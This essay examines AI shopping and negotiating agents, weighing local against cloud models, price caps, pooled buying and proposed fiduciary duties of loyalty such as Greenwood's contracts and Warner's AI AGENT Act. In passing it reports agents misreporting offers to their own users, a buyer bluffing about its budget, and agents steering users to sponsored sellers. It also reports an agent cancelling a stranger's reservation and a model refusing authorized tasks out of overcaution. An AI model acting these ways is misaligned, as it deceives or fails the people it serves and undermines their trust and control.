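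Small models are therefore weak negotiators partly because of their training, which people can change if the weights are open. This training needs no personal data, so one group could do it and share the result. But the trained buyer also bluffed, telling a seller it could pay at most $30 when its budget was $56, and some users won't want an agent that lies for them.

### Loyalty against capability

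A loyal but weak agent can get its user worse terms than a stronger agent that also serves someone else. Suppose a strong agent that works only for its user would buy a used bike for $500. The table shows estimates of how much more other agents would pay.

| Agent | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Loyal but weaker, with Qwen2.5-7B's 2.2% disadvantage | $11 |
| Strong, but adds an 8% commission to the price | $40 |
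| Loyal but weaker, with the 12.2% disadvantage from Project Deal | $61 |
| Strong, but chooses an offer at twice the price 28% of the time | $140 |

The table is an illustration, not a forecast, because the percentages come from very different goods and the 8% commission is invented. The last row uses the rate from the sponsored-flight experiments for Claude 4.5 Opus, the same model that got the better prices in Project Deal. If the alternative steers its user that heavily, a small loyal agent is clearly the better choice. If the alternative takes only a modest commission, the better choice depends on which estimate of the small agent's disadvantage is more accurate.

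Users who connect their own harness to a cloud model can avoid this choice, but the model's host then sees the most they are willing to spend. The model's maker can also influence how hard the model bargains. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that Anthropic is consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side. That restraint may be good for society, but it might get the user a slightly worse price.

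### Caps, posted prices and pooled buyers

The simplest protection is a price cap in the harness, which blocks any purchase above a fixed amount even if the model goes over budget. Liang and Xu recommend a similar automatic check for weak models. A cap prevents serious overspending but doesn't get the user a good price, and a model given the cap may reveal it or treat it as a target. It therefore seems better to keep the real limit in the harness and give the model a lower figure. The user would then have to approve any price between the two or lose some worthwhile deals.

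The harness can also calculate each offer with ordinary code, leaving the language model only to put it into words. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes such a system for freight brokers. Its designers say this allows a cheaper model without any loss in negotiation quality, and in their tests the system never retracted an offer. A formula is harder to write for an apartment lease, where the rent, the length of the lease and the utilities can all change, than for a single price. Models struggle with such deals too. In *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on them, closed models averaged 37.1 out of 100 as buyers and two open-weight models averaged 22.5. Each model played both sides, and the open-weight models also scored lower as sellers, so their deals seem to have wasted value that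 the two sides could have shared.

Users can avoid bargaining by sending the agent only to shops with posted prices, though used cars and second-hand bikes seldom have a fixed price. In Zhu and colleagues' tests against DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-7B won an average discount of 3.1%, so a user who paid the Camry's retail price instead would pay about $850 more. Paying the posted price removes the risk of a much worse mistake in bargaining, and comparing several shops may recover some of the difference. However, posted prices protect weak buyers only if everyone sees the same ones, and The Business Times describes American retailers using AI for "surveillance pricing", which estimates what price each customer will tolerate.

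Buyers could also pool their demand. If 50 households want the same internet plan, they can share the cost of one strong agent and offer the provider 50 contracts at once. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, expect agents to make this kind of coordination easier but warn of collusion between agents. Pooling works only when many people want the same product. It doesn't work for a single used bike, because the buyers are rivals and the seller can play them off against each other. The households also need to trust whoever runs the shared agent, which brings back the principal-agent problem.

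### Help with the bargaining step

Users can improve results by taking part in the negotiation. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11,200 negotiations with and without an involved user. Involvement raised the payout for the user's side by 13.7% on average, and a conversation before the negotiation began was enough for about half of that gain. Users who only sent messages such as "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing.

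In 14.3% of games, agents misled or pressured their own user, for example by reporting a $48 offer as $52. The "user" was a strong language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, so part of the gain may have come from its advice. The gain was largest for Claude Haiku 4.5, at 19.0%, which fits that explanation. An ordinary person might help less, but a weak local agent might benefit from consulting a strong model before it bargains.

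A local agent can also send only the difficult steps to a cloud model. In *EdgeWise* (2026), a judge decides before each step whether the local model can handle it. This kept most of the cloud model's performance while using it less. The tests covered long tasks in general, and in a negotiation nearly every reply may count as difficult. But Liang and Xu's negotiations averaged about three rounds, so even then the agent would call the cloud model only a few times.

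Each call to a cloud model can reveal the user's limit. *Ask Without Telling* (2026) proposes that the local model turn the task into a different problem with the same structure and replace sensitive values with placeholders. The cloud model returns a plan, and the local model translates it back and fills in the real values. To sell a guitar for at least $400, the agent could ask how to sell a camera for at least X, with an opening price of 1.5 times X. The cloud model wouldn't learn the real price or what the user is selling. But it couldn't use what it knows about guitar prices, and the local model would still have to carry out the plan when the buyer says something the plan doesn't cover.

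## The duty of loyalty in contracts and law

People often hire someone who bargains better than they do, such as a lawyer or broker, and risk that this person secretly takes money from the other side. The law addresses this risk with the duty of loyalty, which requires the person hired to act in the client's interest and avoid undisclosed conflicts of interest. Several proposals from 2026 would extend the duty to AI agents by contract or statute.

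Riedl and Desai describe a shopping agent that picks a $450 offer over a $425 one because its maker has a deal with the seller. A human buyer who did this without telling the client would breach the duty of loyalty, even if $450 was a fair price. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) gives the example of a lawyer who trades stocks on information learned from a client. The lawyer is disloyal whether or not the client loses anything. Human agents can generally keep a side deal only if the client knows about it and agrees.

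Loyalty is one of several duties that the law imposes on fiduciaries, people who have discretion over someone else's affairs. Greenwood lists the others as care, obedience and disclosure. A buyer acting for a client must therefore also search as diligently as a competent colleague would, follow instructions and tell the client what matters.

A program can't owe any of these duties. The law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, much as the appeals judges treated Perplexity's shopping assistant, and a program has no money to pay damages. The duty doesn't automatically pass to the company behind the program. An agency relationship requires the client to have direct control over what the agent does, and Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would find one between a user and an AI company. A user who wants loyalty from the company therefore needs a contract that promises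 it or a new law.

### What companies promise now

Greenwood worked for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, a research project on agents that serve their users. In April 2026 he surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. None of the four companies accepted a duty of loyalty or anything like it. They didn't expressly deny being the user's agent, but they made users responsible for checking the output and for relying on it. Paying for a Pro or Plus plan made no difference. OpenAI's agreement with business customers states explicitly that the two sides "are not legal partners or agents".

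The companies also cap what they will pay if something goes wrong. Anthropic's limit is the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months. Google's is the greater of $200 or the fees from the previous 12 months. Someone who pays $20 a month could get at most $120 from Anthropic or $240 from Google, less than the $410 ticket to Lisbon. The caps may not hold against every kind of claim. Greenwood did the survey before Muse and Dots came out, so their terms could differ. Business customers may have even less protection. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that one major provider's new commercial terms make the customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

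Greenwood regards such terms as ordinary risk management and thinks the companies reasonably worry about taking on every duty in agency law. But he points to a market where software companies accept limited duties. Lawyers need to keep their clients' information privileged, a protection that Bradley Heppner failed to get for his exchanges with Claude. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court extended the privilege to an accountant who was helping a lawyer. Many companies that sell software to law firms therefore agree by contract to act as the firm's confidential agent. They accept the duty because they couldn't sell to law firms without it. Few consumers, such as people shopping for a flight, have that leverage.

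### Loyalty as a list of promises

Greenwood proposes that companies promise specific behaviour that outsiders can test, instead of waiting for courts to decide whether an AI company is legally an agent. He calls this Observable Contractual Loyalty. For example, a company would replace a general promise to be loyal with a promise that no seller's payment will influence a recommendation unless the company discloses it.

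His version pairs a contract listing the company's duties with a file for each user that sets out what the agent may do, including spending limits, approved sellers and excluded products. For the wedding flight, the file might allow up to $500 on three named airlines and require a click before payment. A company that builds an agent on OpenAI's model can make these promises itself, even though OpenAI doesn't. But the promises bind the company only if it puts them in its user agreement, not if it just publishes them on a website.

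The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most American states have adopted, sometimes lets a person undo an electronic purchase made by mistake if the system gave them no chance to correct it. Greenwood thinks that this right may apply when an agent buys something without asking for confirmation, and that companies generally can't remove it by contract.

The weakness of the contract approach is that it's voluntary. A company that earns commissions has little reason to promise to disclose them. Greenwood expects some companies to sell loyalty as a premium service, which could work for businesses and wealthier users but would do little for people who don't pay for their agent.

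### A test with three conflicts of interest

Greenwood also tested whether a model would follow such a contract. He assembled 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and seven about businesses, and put the duties and the user's limits in the system prompt of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. A larger model, GPT-4o, compared each answer with a description of what a loyal agent should do. GPT-4o-mini passed 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones.

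In all seven failures, the model refused a task that Greenwood considered authorized. When a user asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, it replied that valuations were outside its authority. It refused to recommend a restaurant because it treated the list of approved sellers as a list of everything it was allowed to do. Greenwood suspects that the prompt's many warnings made the model too careful. But one refusal, made on privacy grounds, seems defensible. The user had asked for a credit report on a man named John Doe to give to a bank.

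The test says very little about loyalty, because only three of the 47 scenarios contained a conflict of interest. The model passed all three, but a model that failed 63% of such cases would still have had about a 5% chance of doing so:

(1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 5%

One of the three passes was also graded generously, because the model was supposed to disclose affiliate relationships when it recommended televisions and its answer didn't mention any. The perfect score for asking before a purchase is inflated because it includes answers in which the model refused and had no purchase to confirm.

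The system prompt told the model to be loyal and didn't tell it to favour a seller. In the sponsored-flight experiments, where models received both instructions, many kept recommending the sponsor. Greenwood says his pass rates apply only to the scenarios he tested, and he presents the reusable test as the main result. The code is open source, so someone with a local model could replace the scenarios with ones based on their own spending limits and add many more conflicts of interest.

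### Developers and deployers as fiduciaries

Genasci Smith and colleagues don't think voluntary promises are enough. Their policy brief, which Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI published in August 2026, calls on Congress to make two kinds of company fiduciaries: the developer that trained the model and the deployer that offers the agent to users. Both would have at least four obligations:

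- Disclose referral fees, revenue sharing and other commercial ties that could influence the agent.
- Don't let the agent steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
- Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
- Get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in finance.

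The company behind the $450 purchase would clearly have to disclose its deal with the seller. It would also break the second rule if $25 is a material harm. That amount may not be material for one purchase, but the harm adds up if the agent does the same thing every week.

Under the proposal, a company would owe these duties only when an agent under its control acts on a user's behalf, and only for the task the user delegated. The law would start with sectors such as healthcare and finance, where professionals already have fiduciary duties, so it might be some time before it covers an agent that books flights.

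The researchers also doubt that private lawsuits could enforce the duty. Users rarely notice a breach, and each one costs them too little to justify hiring a lawyer. But a company that takes $25 from each of a million users gains $25 million. The researchers therefore want companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Like Kapoor and colleagues, they also want agents to carry credentials.

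### The AI AGENT Act

In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), which covers both agents' access to platforms and their loyalty to users. Users could appoint a "custodial user agent" to act for them on any platform with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. The platform would have to admit the agent through a dedicated interface on fair terms, which would give self-hosted agents a right to the access that shops can deny them today.

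In return, the agent's provider would have to register with the FTC before the agent used the interface. The agent would have to keep records of its actions and show them to the user on request. The provider couldn't sell the user's data or use it for advertising or profiling. The FTC could remove a provider from the register, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine.

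The draft also bans conduct that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". But it defines a custodial user agent as software, and any commission would go to the company that provides the software. A court would probably read the ban as covering the company too. The company would also have trouble defending the $450 purchase under another clause, which forbids acting against the user's reasonable expectations. Still, adding the words "or its provider" would be an easy way to close the gap.

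Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. He was its only sponsor at that point, and it went to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). Its prospects look poor. In September Warner said that "a set of safety protocols" was the only thing Congress could get done in the short term (Reuters, *'I'm not a doomer'*). If the bill hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January, it will lapse and a senator would have to reintroduce it.

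### Registering an agent with oneself as the client

Warner's June draft covers software that people run themselves, even though the word "custodial" suggests an agent in somebody else's care. It defines a provider to include "a user who operates a custodial user agent on the user's own behalf". Someone who runs Hermes Agent at home and wants to use Amazon's interface would therefore have to register with the FTC and owe a provider's duties to themselves.

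This fits awkwardly with the rest of the proposal. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm that analysed the bill as introduced, writes that it assumes people will get their agents from outside companies. Registration could be simple, since the draft lets the FTC accept a provider's own statement that it complies. But the FTC or an approved certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate each registration. If a tenth of the roughly 388,000 people who have starred OpenClaw on GitHub registered at the same time, that would mean

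38,800 ÷ 180 ≈ 216 evaluations a day

Platforms could also refuse a registered agent that failed their security standards. The draft requires those standards to be reasonable and gives the provider 14 days to fix the problem and a right to appeal to the FTC. A home user would have to dispute a refusal by a platform such as Amazon without the lawyers a company has. OpenClaw's default settings, which leave passwords unencrypted and don't use a sandbox, would give a platform fair grounds for refusing it.

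The draft also creates a problem for local agents that hand difficult steps to a cloud model, because an agent may transfer its authority to another company's AI system only if the user specifically agrees and the other system is subject to the same duties. An agent probably doesn't transfer authority by asking a cloud model which of 30 fares is best, but it probably does by letting the model log in and book the flight. None of the four companies in Greenwood's survey accepts such duties in its consumer terms.

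Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser and appear to the website as the user. Home users could keep using such agents without the new interface, but they would lack the protection that comes with it.

### Three objections

The duty of loyalty is a vague standard, and even its supporters disagree about what it requires. Participants at a workshop described in Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* debated whether an agent should merely do no harm or must actively advance the user's interests. In an example from Davis Wright Tremaine, a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that costs far more than the user expected. It isn't obvious whether that is disloyalty, carelessness or a reasonable reading of the request.

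Vague duties could also make agents too cautious. Warner's draft forbids an agent to act in a way that will cause the user "any reasonably foreseeable harm", and users can't waive this duty. To avoid a fine, a company might make its agent refuse to book the Lisbon flight after the ear operation, even though a warning would be enough.

Supporters can reply that courts have long applied broad duties to lawyers and trustees, and that some cases are easy. In one such case, from The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, an agent should book the cheapest flight that meets the traveller's criteria, even if another airline pays a bigger kickback. A law could start with hidden payments and leave harder questions to contracts like Greenwood's. Warner's draft also allows independent bodies to publish detailed standards, and an agent they certified would count as compliant unless someone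 proved otherwise.

**It would burden small developers.** Volunteers who maintain a free agent can't afford the certification and lawyers that a large company can. Under Warner's draft, anyone who "operates or offers" an agent is a provider. If publishing free code counts as offering an agent, the volunteers would have to ensure that copies they can't see or change meet the duties. Small companies might stop releasing agents, leaving users with the platform agents whose competitors the bill is meant to help.

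The duties are easier to meet for a developer who takes no commissions and collects no data, because there is little to disclose and there are no data sales to stop. Genasci Smith and colleagues also avoid much of the problem by limiting the duty to agents under a company's control, which seems right. For example, Nous Research could be responsible for what it puts in an update without being responsible for how a stranger later edits SOUL.md.

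**Disclosure would be enough.** FTC guidelines already call for people to disclose commercial ties that could affect how much weight a recommendation deserves. Extending these guidelines to agents would be cheaper than creating a new legal duty and would let companies keep offering free agents funded by commissions. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the bill's duties to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees, which would hurt people who can't afford them.

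Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that disclosure works only if people have the time and skill to judge it and an alternative to switch to. Users of an agent also can't see the options it rejected. A user who reads "we earn a commission from this seller" still doesn't learn about the $425 offer.

A stronger disclosure rule could require the agent to show the cheapest comparable offer it found. This would solve the $450 case and be easier to check than a general duty of loyalty. It wouldn't help users who let the agent buy without asking, or whose agent avoided searching where the cheaper offers were. A ban on hidden payments seems necessary for those cases.

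### Who is liable for an agent at home

Running the agent at home removes the company that would profit from the $450 purchase, but it may also remove the company that could be held responsible for other failures. The table shows who would owe the user a duty of loyalty in each set-up. The entries for the two proposals are interpretations because no court has applied either proposal.

| | A company's agent | The user's harness with a cloud model | Fully local agent |
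|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Nobody, unless a contract creates the duty | Nobody, unless a contract creates the duty | Nobody |
| Genasci Smith and colleagues' proposal | The deployer and the model's developer | Perhaps the model's developer | Probably nobody |
| Warner's June draft | The company | The user | The user |

The empty entry in the last column matters little for loyalty in the narrow sense, but the duty of care disappears too. A local model that books the wrong date can cost its user just as much as a cloud model. Hermes Agent's MIT licence and Qwen3.8-27B's Apache licence both disclaim liability for such losses. Greenwood's reading of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act may not help either, because the rule is written for people who make a mistake while using someone else's automated system, and here the buyer owns the system that made the mistake.

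People who run agents at home currently give up little legal recourse. Anthropic's liability cap would limit a $20-a-month subscriber to $120, and the subscriber would first have to show that the company was at fault. Warner's bill wouldn't necessarily get subscribers more, since Davis Wright Tremaine finds that it doesn't settle who pays when an agent makes an unauthorized purchase. If a later law made companies refund such losses, running an agent at home would become more expensive by comparison, especially with a small model that makes more mistakes.

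Some people involved with a local agent still have conflicts of interest, such as tool developers who earn affiliate commissions. A law could hold those tool developers responsible for hidden payments without also holding the harness developers responsible. But a fare-search service would normally owe the user no loyalty, because it doesn't claim to act for them.

The user may also be liable for harm the agent causes other people. In October 2026, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would apply the federal hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards.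 The senators are mainly concerned with large AI companies, but the bill could also apply to a person who runs OpenClaw at home.

The user of the OpenClaw agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation might not be liable for the first cancellation, because they may not have known beforehand that it would try this. Letting the agent continue after it had reported what it did would be much harder to defend. If the agent were a company's, the company might share the blame.

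Users could restore some accountability by paying someone to maintain their local agent under a contract like Greenwood's. The maintainer could promise to take no money from sellers, report every change to the system prompt, install security fixes within a week and cover up to $1,000 of losses if it breaks these promises. The maintainer would need insurance, because a small firm might otherwise be unable to pay a claim. Users would also have to trust it with access to their machines.

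Someone who runs the whole system alone has no one to sign such a contract with. They can still use the second of Greenwood's documents, the list of what the agent may do, and have the harness enforce it. Like a price cap, the list can block a bad purchase before it happens, which matters more when there is no company to ask for a refund.
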